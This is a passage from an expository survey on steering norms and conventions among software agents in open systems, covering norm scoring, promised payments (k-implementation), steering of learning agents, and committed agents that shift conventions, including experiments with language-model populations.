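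The designer doesn't yet have enough evidence to put resources into spreading this norm or to dismiss it. With ten cases of each kind, the true difference could easily be 30 percentage points in either direction. The comparison can also mislead if the agents that state closing dates are more careful in general and would have fewer disputes anyway.

IRON itself would probably keep the norm. In the traffic experiments, it dropped a norm only if one of the norm's scores stayed below 0.2. It counted a collision after complying five times as much as a safe outcome, and a collision after a violation twice as much as a harmless violation. With those weights, the same 20 invitations would score 0.44 for effectiveness and 0.33 for necessity, both well above 0.2.

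A low bar makes sense for traffic. IRON kept a norm that required cars to stop if the car in front was heading the same way. Breaking it was usually harmless, so its necessity was only 0.33, but occasionally it caused a crash. Morales and colleagues call such norms preventive. The basic counts don't record how bad an outcome was, so the designer has to judge severity separately. If both disputes over undated invitations ended in court and the other two disputes ended in complaints, the closing date would be worth encouraging after all.

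At the junction, the scores were good enough for IRON to find a set of norms that prevented collisions as long as cars obeyed it. It did so in all 100 runs in which cars ignored the norms 30% of the time. With one such set, cars took 27 time steps on average to reach their destination, compared with 46 under traffic lights. IRON still settled on a stable set in every run when cars broke the norms half the time, but it could not do so when they broke them more than 80% of the time.

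Even so, the norms' effectiveness averaged only about 90%. When several norms applied before a collision, IRON counted the collision against all of them because it couldn't identify which one was at fault. When every agent obeys a norm, its necessity can't be calculated, so the designer can't learn from the log whether the norm is still needed.

### Whose goals count, and what the scores miss

Agents on a posting site can disagree about what a bad outcome is, whereas nobody at a junction wants a collision. In their simulated community, Morales and colleagues let the users decide, counting a post as a conflict if enough users have viewed it and the share who complained is above a threshold. This works if complaints are honest, and in the simulation they always carried the correct label. On a real site, sellers might complain about every post that compares their prices. IRON would then rate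 a ban on price comparisons as highly necessary, even though it would hurt buyers.

Haynes and colleagues point out that an individual agent, the designer and an outside regulator can judge the same norm differently. Sellers may like a norm against undercutting each other, while buyers dislike it and a competition authority considers it illegal. A norm is easier to judge in a system with one purpose, such as a file-sharing network, where the designer can ask whether the norm makes sharing more efficient. If the members have no common goals, there may be no overall answer to whether a norm is good, and the community needs some way of deciding, such as a vote.

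Even when everyone agrees on the goals, scoring a norm by what happens right after each action misses its effects elsewhere. Suppose agents begin to insist on closing dates, and disputes fall. But some small buyers stop posting invitations because they don't know when they'll be ready to decide. The missing invitations count as neither compliance nor violations, so the norm scores very well while trade on the site shrinks.

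In 2014, Haynes and colleagues proposed a measure that could capture such effects. They define a norm's impact as the difference it makes to how well an organisation achieves its goals, and they estimate it by simulating the organisation with and without the norm. For the posting site, the designer could compare the number of completed trades in the two simulations, which would reflect the loss of the small buyers. But the estimate is only as accurate as the model, and a designer who can't see inside the agents would have to guess how they'd respond to the norm, which is most of what the simulation is meant to predict.

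The designer could test the guess with a trial on the site itself, encouraging closing dates in a randomly chosen half of the communities and comparing trades, disputes and departures with the other half. The second half would serve as the control group that the before-and-after figures for Moltbook lacked. Agents that move between communities would make the comparison less reliable, and the designer would have to start influencing the norm before knowing whether it was worth having.

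## How far can promised payments change what agents do?

A designer who has found a norm worth encouraging can offer to pay the agents that keep it. In *K-Implementation*, first presented in 2003, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) worked out how little such an offer can cost. Their designer, whom they call an interested party, can promise payments that depend on what all the agents do, and the agents believe the promises. The designer can't change the game, forbid an action, or fine anyone. A network manager who can't rewrite the network's protocol is in this position, and so is a broker who can't change the rules of someone else's auction.

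### The price of an outcome

An outcome is a list of actions, one for each agent. One action dominates another if it earns at least as much whatever the other agents do, and more in at least one case. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated actions. This is weaker than assuming that agents play an equilibrium, because an agent can avoid dominated actions without predicting what anyone else will do.

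The designer starts with a set of acceptable outcomes and adds promised payments to the agents' payoffs. The promises are a *k*-implementation of that set if agents that avoid dominated actions always end up at an acceptable outcome, and the designer never owes more than *k* in total at any outcome these agents could reach.

Suppose the designer wants one particular outcome, *z*. Let *zᵢ* be agent *i*'s action in *z*, *z₋ᵢ* the other agents' actions, and *Uᵢ* agent *i*'s payoff before any promises. The lowest possible price of *z* is

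k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [ Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ]

In words, the designer finds the most that each agent could gain by departing from *z* alone, and adds up these amounts.

The argument is the same for each agent. Paying the agent for any action other than *zᵢ* would make *zᵢ* less attractive, so the designer promises payment only for *zᵢ*. For *zᵢ* to be dominant, the payment must cover whatever the agent could gain by doing something else, for every combination of actions by the others. If the others keep to *z*, that gain is the amount in brackets, so the designer can't promise less. If the others depart from *z*, the designer may have to promise a lot, but never has to pay it, because the other agents have the same kind of incentive to keep to *z*. The designer can add a little to one of these unpaid promises to give *zᵢ* the strict advantage that dominance requires. Every agent then keeps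 to *z*, and the designer pays exactly the sum in the formula.

An outcome therefore costs nothing exactly when it is an equilibrium. No term in the sum can be negative, because an agent can always stay with *zᵢ* and gain zero. The sum is zero exactly when every term is zero, so that no agent can gain by departing alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

### Promises that never fall due

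Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate the free case with two agents that each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it is alone in using the fast provider and 4 if it is alone in using the slow one. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves and so do their payoffs.

| | B uses fast | B uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **A uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

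The agents do best if they use different providers, but they can do that in two ways and may end up at the same provider. The designer therefore promises to pay A 10 if both use the fast provider, and to pay B 10 if both use the slow one.

| | B uses fast | B uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **A uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The fast provider is now better for A whatever B does (13 rather than 4, or 6 rather than 2), and the slow one is better for B whatever A does (4 rather than 3, or 12 rather than 6). So A chooses the fast provider, B chooses the slow one, and the designer pays nothing.

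B may complain about always getting the slow provider. Monderer and Tennenholtz also describe a scheme in which the designer draws an outcome at random, privately recommends an action to each agent, and promises to pay an agent that follows its recommendation when another agent doesn't. If the designer tosses a coin to decide who gets the fast provider, each agent averages 5, and the designer again pays nothing.

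### Payments that fall due every time

Both agents checking images for copyright isn't an equilibrium, so getting them to do it requires paying them. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each agent gets 3 if both check and 1 if neither does. If only one checks, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. When both check, each could therefore gain 2 by skipping, so the price of getting both to check is 2 + 2 = 4.

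The designer promises 2 points to an agent that checks when the other also checks, and slightly more than 1 point to an agent that checks alone. If the other agent checks, checking and skipping now both earn 5. If the other skips, checking earns slightly more than the 1 point from skipping. Checking is therefore dominant, so both agents check and the designer owes a total of 4 points every round.

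A large enough penalty would have the same effect, but no one would have to pay it once everyone was checking. With rewards, the designer pays more as more agents comply. Even one cent per post would have cost Moltbook's operator $13,000 for the site's 1.3 million posts in 40 days. In the two-agent example, checking raises the agents' combined payoff from 2 to 6 before payments, and the designer spends the same amount, 4, to bring this about. The designer therefore needs some further reason to pay, such as avoiding lawsuits.

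### Do the assumptions hold in an open system?

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the designer can observe the actions being paid for. On the posting site, the designer can see an image but not whether the agent checked it first. The designer could pay for images that turn out not to infringe copyright, but this would reward lucky agents as well as careful ones.

If agents have private information, payments may fail however large they are. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, an agent knows which of two situations it is in, but the designer doesn't, so the designer has to offer the same payments in both. The designer wants the agent to choose U in the first situation and D in the second. If the other agent takes one particular action, D earns 7 more than U in the first situation, and U earns 1 more than D in the second. The payment for U would therefore have to be at least 7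 higher than the payment for D and also at least 1 lower, which is impossible. Monderer and Tennenholtz found an exception in certain auctions that never give a bidder goods that add nothing to the value of its bid. In these auctions, the designer can secure some equilibria for free without knowing what the goods are worth to the bidders.

The formula also requires the agents' payoffs, and a designer who can't observe them has to guess. Suppose half the agents on the posting site gain 1 by skipping a check and half gain 4. A uniform payment has to be 4 to persuade everyone, which overpays the first half by 3 each time. The problem is smaller when the target is an equilibrium, because the designer can promise more than enough and still expect to pay nothing.

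If the promised payments are generous, however, agents can collude to collect them. In the example with two providers, the agents would get a total of 16 if both used the fast one and 10 if they separated. A could pass 4 of its 13 points to B, leaving them with 9 and 7 instead of 6 and 4, and the designer would owe 10. Monderer and Tennenholtz left collusion for future work, but smaller promises would prevent it here. A promise of 1 to A and 4 to B is just enough to make the desired actions dominant, and sharing a provider would then earn the pair only 7 or 8. Collusion is even easier for an owner who secretly runs both accounts.

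Large promises are also risky if agents malfunction. If B has a bug and uses the fast provider by mistake, the designer owes A 10. The promises work only if the agents believe that the designer would pay in such a case. A marketplace that has paid its sellers on time for years can probably rely on its reputation, but a site that opened last week may need to deposit the money with a third party.

Even if an agent avoids dominated actions, a promised payment can change what it does only if it knows about the promise and wants the payment. An agent whose owner cares only about attention may ignore the promise.

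Someone other than the designer may also promise payments. An equilibrium that is bad for everyone is as cheap to implement as a good one, so a hostile outsider could move agents to it without paying anything. In *Manipulation in Games*, Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues found that a malicious payer can often harm the players by more than it spends.

### Is it hard to find the cheapest promises?

The designer can calculate the price of one outcome with a few subtractions. Finding the cheapest promises that keep agents within a set of several acceptable outcomes is harder. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

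Their proof turned a logic puzzle into a game in which promises costing at most 2 were supposed to exist only if the puzzle had a solution. But such promises also exist for some unsolvable puzzles. Later papers credit *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) with finding this flaw.

The conclusion was correct despite the faulty proof. *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gives two new proofs, one using a game with six agents and the other using only two agents but allowing a random mixture of actions to dominate an action. *Game Implementation* (2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard for two agents even if the designer isn't willing to pay anything. It is also NP-hard if the promises must leave every desired action open to the agents, a version that Monderer and Tennenholtz believed they could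 solve quickly. Deng and colleagues also called the original problem NP-complete, which would mean that anyone with the right evidence could quickly confirm that cheap enough promises exist. According to *Game Implementation*, this additional claim remains unproved.

These results apply to the worst cases. In experiments, Deng and colleagues found good approximate answers by solving a related problem that limits the payment to each agent instead of the total. For the designer of an open system, learning the agents' payoffs is probably a bigger obstacle than the calculation.

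### Paying agents to move first

Promises can be free only if agents work out what the promises imply before acting. Suppose two agents both quote prices in dollars and the designer would prefer euros. As before, each gets 1 if the currencies match and 0 if they don't. The designer could promise each agent 1 for quoting euros if the other quotes dollars. Quoting euros would then be dominant, so both would switch and the designer would owe nothing.

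*Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers simpler agents, which choose the best response to what the others did in the previous round. Each of the two agents expects the other to quote dollars again, and so expects to lose 1 by switching to euros. The designer therefore has to pay each of them 1. Both then quote euros, and neither needs another payment to continue. The designer spends 2 once, whereas getting agents to check images costs 4 in every round.

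Huang and colleagues compare this kind of transition to governments subsidising electric cars until drivers no longer need the subsidy. They study one agent that deals with many others, as a monopolist does with its customers. The cheapest route to the better equilibrium may involve several intermediate steps, and even deciding whether a free route exists is NP-complete. The designer can calculate the cheapest route efficiently if the number of other agents, or the number of actions each of them can take, is fixed.

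### Steering agents that learn

Many agents learn from experience, and the designer may not know how. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners, meaning that their average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An agent's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round and what it actually earned. Many standard learning algorithms are no-regret.

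The designer in this setting knows the game, watches the agents play it repeatedly, and can pay them but not fine them. The designer wants the agents to end up playing a chosen equilibrium and the average payment per round to shrink towards zero.

In games with a single step, such as choosing a provider, payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The payment rule gives each agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium a small bonus, plus an extra 1 if any other agent doesn't play its part. The extra 1 is a promise of the kind Monderer and Tennenholtz describe, and the designer has to pay it less and less often as the agents learn. The bonus makes the target action strictly better than the alternatives, so an agent that kept choosing something else would accumulate regret. A smaller bonus costs less but gives the agents less reason to change, so the designer adjusts it to the number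 of rounds.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works. If each agent's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, their upper limit on the average payment is inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, so it halves when the number of rounds increases 16-fold. Total spending can still rise, because 16 times as many rounds at half the average payment cost eight times as much.

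No fixed total budget guarantees success, however long the designer waits. Agents at a bad equilibrium have no regret unless the designer makes some other action more attractive, and a designer with a fixed budget can afford to do that only a limited number of times. The proof uses agents that return to the bad equilibrium whenever they can do so without regret. Real learning programs might well stay at the good equilibrium, but a designer who knows nothing else about them can't count on this.

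The guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. With two agents whose regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the limit on the average payment falls below a tenth of the largest payoff only after about 10 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to minimize the constants in their formulas, so steering may be much faster in practice. But the theory assumes that the same agents play the same game throughout. In an open system, many agents will leave long before they have learned much, and their replacements may have to start from the beginning.

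Interactions with several steps are harder to steer because the designer sees only what agents did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which all the agents do best if they cooperate, but an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing. The designer needs to pay the first agent to cooperate without having to keep paying once everyone does. The only suitable opportunity arises so rarely that, with *n* agents, the payment has to be more than about *n*/2 times the largest payoff. So no fixed limit on individual payments works for every game. Steering becomes possible if the limit can rise with the number of rounds, but halving the guaranteed average takes 256 times as many rounds.

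Steering with vanishing payments also works only if the target is an equilibrium. If both agents checked images in nearly every round, each could gain 2 points per round by skipping instead. Unless the designer kept paying them about that much, their regret would grow steadily, and no-regret learners would eventually stop checking. A designer can therefore move learning agents cheaply from dollars to euros, but has to keep paying them to check images.

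### Learning what each agent wants

A designer who doesn't know the agents' payoffs can try different incentives and see how the agents react. *Inducing Desirable Behaviour through an Incentives Infrastructure*, by Centeno, Billhardt and Ossowski, assigns each agent a program called an incentivator. All of the agent's actions pass through it, much as they would through a governor in an electronic institution. The incentivator can offer to change something the agent may care about, such as its fee, if the agent takes a particular action.

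The incentivator scores each kind of incentive by whether the agent then does what the system wanted:

new score = old score + α × (result − old score)

The result is +1 if the agent took the desired action and −1 if it didn't, and α sets how quickly the score changes. The incentivator usually chooses the incentive with the highest score but occasionally tries another at random. It learns how large the change should be in the same way. It can't tell whether an agent would have taken the action anyway, so it may reward agents for actions they had already planned.

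Centeno and Billhardt (2011), in *Adaptive Regulation of Open MAS*, tested a version of this incentive method on 50 simulated agents sharing a file. They compared it with three fixed norms, such as a duty to upload when at least a quarter of an agent's bandwidth was free. The system detected every violation of these norms and raised the offender's fee by 5 units. Under either method, 49 of the 50 agents obtained the whole file, though downloads took longer with incentives because the incentivators had to learn. With both methods together, all 50 agents obtained it, and downloads took only slightly longer than with norms alone.

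This comparison favoured the fixed norms, because Centeno and Billhardt assumed perfect detection and deliberately chose agents sensitive to fees. When they made the agents less sensitive to the penalties, incentives clearly did better.

Evidence from the earlier design is more mixed. Centeno and colleagues placed 30 agents on a grid. The system's goal was to keep them near the centre, while the agents' goals were to reach a corner, stand on a favourite colour, and save money. A fixed norm fined any agent that moved more than 10 squares from the centre. Incentivators could instead recolour squares or adjust an agent's money. When the agents' preferences were random, incentives gave better results for both the system and the agents. When the agents cared little about money, the system did only slightly better with incentives than with the norm, even though fines should have influenced these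 agents least.

On the posting site, an incentivator could adjust an agent's fees, its posting limit, or how prominently its posts appear. Raising a fee is a penalty, so this method gives the designer more power than Monderer and Tennenholtz allow. The incentivator learns to offer larger incentives to an agent that ignores small ones, so a patient agent could profit by misbehaving until the offer improves. The experiments didn't include agents that tried this.

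### Agents that pay each other

Agents can also give each other a reason to cooperate, so the designer doesn't have to pay. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that agents sign a binding agreement to give each other a fixed share of their earnings, so that each agent benefits when the others do well. The question is how much of its earnings an agent can keep while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do.

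Suppose each of the two agents that check images keeps a share *s* of its earnings and gives the rest to the other. If both check, the transfers cancel out and each gets 3. An agent that skips while the other checks earns 5 but keeps only 5*s*, which is less than 3 if *s* is below 3/5. If the other agent skips, checking brings 5(1 − *s*) from the other's earnings, while skipping brings 1, so checking is better if *s* is below 4/5. Checking is therefore better whatever the other agent does, as long as each keeps less than 60% of its earnings. Willis and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with less temptation, in which an agent that defects alone gets 4 instead of 5, and find a limit of 75%.

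This seems cheaper than promised payments, because when both agents check, neither pays anything on balance, whereas the designer would otherwise pay 4 per round. But someone has to enforce the agreement. The designer could offer to collect the agents' earnings and divide them as agreed, or the agents could use a smart contract, a program that makes the transfers automatically. Neither method works for earnings that an agent can't hand over, such as its readers' attention.

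Larger groups may have to share more. In one three-agent game that Willis and colleagues describe, an agent that cooperates helps both of the others equally, and agents can keep at most 60% of their earnings. In another, each agent helps only the next one in a circle, and agents can keep up to 75% if each shares its earnings only with the agent that helps it. In a large community where every agent's behaviour affects all the others, agents might have to give away almost everything. An agent might also prefer to stay out of the agreement and benefit from the good behaviour of those that signed it.

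### Can payments weaken other motives?

Economists and psychologists have long worried that payments can crowd out other reasons for doing something, such as a sense of duty. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, in which day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

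An agent that only maximises its earnings has no such motive to lose, but its owner might. Suppose an owner has set an agent to check images because checking seems the decent thing to do, even though skipping a check would gain 2 points. The designer then offers 1 point per check. If the owner starts to treat checking as a business decision, the agent will stop, because skipping still gains 1 point more than checking, and the designer would have done better to offer nothing.

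Payments could also weaken the norm. If agents are paid to check, others may see an agent that skips checking as turning down an offer, and have less reason to punish it. Promised payments that never come due seem less likely to have this effect, since nobody gets paid for following the norm.

A designer could test for crowding out by running a randomised trial like the one for closing dates and withdrawing the payments after a few weeks. If checking then fell below the level in communities that never received them, the payments probably displaced some other motive.

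## Can a few committed agents, or a change in who meets whom, shift a whole population?

A designer can add some agents of its own instead of paying other people's. A committed agent keeps to one behaviour whatever the others do. On the posting site, the designer could open 20 accounts whose agents always quote prices in euros, and wait for other agents to find that they complete more trades when they do the same. The designer doesn't need to know how the other agents work, as long as they tend to repeat whatever has earned them most.

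### Why learners give way to an agent that doesn't

Suppose an agent scores each currency much as an incentivator scores incentives, moving the score of the currency it used a quarter of the way towards the latest payoff. Both scores start at 0.5, and a match gives a payoff of 1 and a mismatch 0, as before. If the agent meets a partner that always quotes euros, it will prefer euros afterwards, whichever currency it quotes. Quoting dollars lowers its dollar score to 0.375, and quoting euros raises its euro score to 0.625.

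When two learners quote different currencies, each lowers its score for the currency it used. Each therefore moves towards the other's choice, and the population doesn't consistently shift towards either currency. A committed agent never changes its currency, so only its partner adjusts.

*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) studied populations in which agents learn only from their own dealings with a changing series of partners. *Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents* (Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka, 2012) reports that four agents fixed on one of two options were enough to make a population of 3,000 adopt it. If partners meet at random, a learner in such a population meets one of the four only about once in 750 meetings.

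So few can be enough because the two options are equally good and no convention exists yet. As with euros and dollars, whatever gives one option a bare majority decides the outcome. The committed agents' persistence probably matters more than their head start of four, which is too small to explain the result. If each of the other 2,996 agents tossed a coin once and the majority then won, the committed agents' option would win only about 53% of the time. While the population is near an even split, chance pushes it one way and then the other, and these pushes partly cancel out, but the committed agents always push in the same direction.

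### Choosing among ten billion vocabularies

Franks and colleagues pointed out that this setting is unusually easy, because there are only two options and any agent can meet any other. They tested a harder one, in which 1,000 agents had to agree on a vocabulary linking ten words to ten concepts. There are ten billion possible vocabularies. The best have a different word for each concept, while in poor ones several words mean the same thing and some concepts have no word.

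Each agent could talk only to its neighbours on a network in which a few agents had very many links. Occasionally, an agent sent its neighbours part of its vocabulary, along with a rating of how well the whole vocabulary worked. Agents copied from the neighbour whose vocabulary had the highest rating. The committed agents all had the same ideal vocabulary, and they sent it out like everyone else but never copied from others.

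| Committed agents among 1,000 | Position in the network | Runs in which the most common vocabulary was theirs or nearly theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fewest links | 20% |
| 5 | Random | 46% |
| 5 | Most links | 66% |
| 10 | Most links | 100% |
| 100 | Random | 100% |

"Nearly" means that at most two of the ten words differed. With 30 runs in each row, the difference between 46% and 66% could be due to chance. Choosing the best-connected positions has a bigger effect, because a designer who can do so needs about a tenth as many agents to be sure of the result.

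The committed agents let the designer control which vocabulary became most common, but they did less to increase agreement. When Franks and colleagues placed 100 of them at random, 743 agents ended up with the most common vocabulary. The number was 726 when they instead used 100 ordinary agents that started with the same good vocabulary but could change it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from introducing a good vocabulary early. A designer who can't keep agents running for months might do nearly as well by persuading many owners to start with a good convention, as long as it doesn't matter which good convention spreads.

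Committed agents can also do harm. Franks and colleagues gave 50 of them the same randomly generated vocabulary, which was usually a poor one. In a run with no committed agents, the largest group of agents with a shared vocabulary had 735 members. With the 50 committed agents, it had 566 in a typical run and 445 in a bad one. The damage was smaller when each committed agent had a different poor vocabulary. Most agents didn't adopt the poor vocabulary, because they copied from the neighbours with the highest ratings, but its presence still made agreement harder. Franks and colleagues assumed that these ratings were honest. In an open system, an agent could give a terrible vocabulary a perfect rating, which might do much more harm.

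Owners can also program their agents to look for a role model. Franks and colleagues describe work by Oh and Smith in which some agents lead and others copy them, so the followers don't have to find a solution themselves. This should suit an open system, since a newcomer can copy a leader instead of learning by trial and error. The designer could supply the leaders, but these leaders would influence only the agents that chose to follow them.

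### Overturning a convention that already exists

Four agents would have had little chance of shifting 2,996 that had already settled on the other option. If all the uncommitted agents quote dollars, one that knows the true share of agents quoting each currency gains by switching to euros only when more than half the population is committed to euros.

Learners judge by recent experience, however, and this lowers the number. Suppose each learner remembers its last three partners and quotes the currency that at least two of them used. A share *c* of the population is committed to euros, and a share *x*, which includes them, currently quotes euros. The chance that at least two of three random partners quoted euros is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, so the share changes as follows:

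new *x* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

If 10% of agents are committed, about 3% of learners meet two or more of them among their last three partners and switch. This raises *x* to 12.5% and a few more learners switch, but the increases shrink and *x* stops at about 17%. If 15% are committed, *x* rises to 20%, then 24%, then 27%, and continues until everyone quotes euros. The critical mass, the share of committed agents at which the outcome changes, is one ninth here, or about 11%. If learners remember five partners instead of three, the critical mass is about 17%, because a minority of agents is less likely to make up most of a larger sample of partners.

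Real networks do not fit this formula neatly. In *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) gave 1,000 learners 5,000 time steps to settle on one of ten options. They then turned some of the best-connected followers of the leading convention into committed agents for the second most popular one. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, 20 committed agents weakened the leading convention but did not replace it, while 40 did. On a network of local clusters, 40 were again enough to replace it, though a complete change took 70. On a network with random links, the change took between 80 and 100.

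The committed agents didn't have to stay forever. On the first network, the old convention recovered when 40 of them left after 500 steps, but not when they left after 1,000. On the clustered network, they had to stay for 1,500. Marchant and colleagues measured the cost of an intervention as the number of committed agents multiplied by the time they stayed. Adding agents reduced this cost, because the time needed fell by a larger factor than the number of agents rose. A designer who pays for every hour an agent runs would therefore spend less by using many agents briefly. If the designer instead pays once for each agent, it is cheaper to use the smallest number that works and leave them there.

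Sometimes a designer knows that a convention is bad but not what should replace it. Marchant and colleagues tested this case too, by dividing the committed agents among seven unpopular options. They used 100 agents on the first network and 200 on the clustered one, where 100 weren't enough. A new convention then formed, but nobody could predict which. It gained several hundred more followers if the committed agents left after 2,000 steps, because their continued presence hindered the new convention as well as the old one.

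Two features of this experiment made the designer's job easier. The learners, even those that had settled on one option, tried a random option a quarter of the time, and the committed agents took over existing positions with many links. On the posting site, the designer can't take over a popular account, and a new account starts with no followers. Marchant and colleagues suggest that paying an agent to keep to one behaviour is equivalent to inserting a committed agent, so the designer could pay popular accounts to do this for a while. The designer could also show its own agents' posts to more readers.

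The network stayed the same in both experiments. *Convention Emergence and Influence in Dynamic Topologies* (Marchant, Griffiths and Leeke, 2015) examines committed agents on changing networks, which are closer to an open system. A well-connected position is less useful there if the neighbours soon leave.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention in groups of human volunteers. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports that the results support a critical mass of about 25%. It also cites theoretical estimates from 10% to 40%, and observations of real societies in which as few as 0.3% of people set off a large change. The 25% figure is therefore a reasonable first guess for people in a simple coordination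 game, but a designer can't rely on it as a constant.

### Language models that agree on a name

Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of game with language models. In their main experiment, 24 agents all used the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five rounds, including what its partner chose in each. The instructions described a long game with one partner, with no mention of a wider population, so no agent was trying to bring about general agreement.

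With each of the four models, the agents still settled on a single letter, by about the 15th round for three of the models and later for Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

Ashery and colleagues found that, for most models, the winning letter was not random when agents had only two options, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds picked each about half the time, and no model showed a statistically significant preference. Yet all 40 Llama 3 populations settled on M, which single agents had chosen slightly less than half the time. So did all 40 Llama 3.1 populations and 36 of 40 Llama 2 populations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations split 26 to 14, which could easily be chance.

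The preference for M appears only once agents have a history. After one round, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated a choice that had matched and abandoned one that hadn't, whichever letter it was. After two failures, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, agents chose M about 56% of the time. More agents then met partners that chose M, were rewarded for matching them, and chose it again.

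Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, concludes that someone could inspect every agent and still miss the preference that ends up governing the group. A designer therefore has to test agents as a group, rather than one at a time, to see which conventions they will drift towards.

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent meetings ended in a match. For every model except Llama 3, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

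| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger name (M) | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker name (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without outside pressure. A designer would need a large permanent group of committed agents to keep them using Q, but none to get them to use M. It therefore helps to find out whether the population already leans towards the desired convention before adding committed agents.

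The exact shares are less reliable than the differences between conventions. Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five, which probably made them easier to sway, and Ashery and colleagues ran that experiment only three times. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. More importantly for open systems, every population used a single model, whereas agents on the posting site would run on many. If some models lean towards one convention and some towards another, the leanings might cancel out or one might dominate, and we can't tell which from single-model results.

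### Changing who meets whom

A designer can also shift a population without adding any agents, by changing who deals with whom. The posting site already does this whenever it decides which posts each agent sees.

Changing who meets whom helps most when a small group keeps using a rival convention. Suppose 95% of agents quote dollars, but one agent has five trading partners and three of them quote euros. Quoting euros earns it 3/5 on average and quoting dollars earns 2/5, so it has no reason to change, whatever the rest of the population does. If its euro-quoting partners are in the same position, the group can last indefinitely. If the designer replaces one of those partners with an outsider that quotes dollars, the two averages swap and the agent gains by switching. Once it switches, its remaining partners in the group have less reason to keep quoting euros.

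Daniel Villatoro and colleagues developed methods of this kind, which Marchant and colleagues describe as finding the patterns of links that protect such groups and then targeting those patterns. Clusters do seem to be an obstacle. When Franks and colleagues tested a clustered network without committed agents, the population split into many small groups. In one typical run, the largest group had only 46 of the 1,000 agents.

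A designer can also use clusters instead of breaking them up. If buyers in one community prefer euros and those in another prefer dollars, the population may not need a single convention. *The Effects of Fixed-Strategy Agents on Local Convention Emergence in Multi-agent Systems* reports that a few committed agents are enough to set the convention within a community, and that adding more of them usually speeds up its emergence.

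Agents can rewire the network themselves by dropping partners that behave differently. This can backfire for conventions. If agents that quote euros drop every partner that quotes dollars, they end up dealing only with each other, and the rival convention becomes more secure. Dropping partners makes more sense when the behaviour is harmful. In the game about checking images for copyright, an agent gains 2 points by skipping a check when its partner checks. If the partner then refuses to deal with it again, the agent loses the 3 points it would have earned from each later meeting in which both checked. Skipping is therefore a bad choice if the agent expects even one more such meeting, unless it can easily find a new partner that doesn't know what it did. The agent also keeps its other partners, so a site may prefer to bar serious offenders altogether.

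Changing who can communicate doesn't always move a population the right way. Franks and colleagues mention Garlick and Chli's simulation of civil unrest, in which restricting communication strongly affected whether the population ended up peaceful or rebellious. The direction of the effect depended on the population's existing state. A designer who separates communities to contain a bad convention may therefore protect it instead.

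### Why setting an example fails when compliance is costly

These experiments all involve conventions, where agents gain by matching each other. Committed agents have the opposite effect in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gains 2 points by skipping a copyright check when its partner checks, and only 1 when its partner doesn't. So when the designer adds agents that always check, the other agents gain more by skipping.

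Punishment can change this. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's argument that norms can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose each agent that checks also imposes a 3-point penalty on a partner that doesn't and, for simplicity, loses no points by doing so.

| | B checks | B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
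| **A does not check** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents checking is now an equilibrium, and so is neither checking. If a share *p* of the population checks, checking earns 3*p* on average and skipping earns 1 + *p*, so checking is better when *p* is above one half. This is the same threshold as for euros and dollars, and committed agents can now help the population cross it. But they have to punish as well as check, and the site has to give them a way to do it. Their advantage over ordinary agents is that they won't gradually stop punishing to protect their own payoffs, as the agents in Axelrod's game did, because the designer bears the loss.

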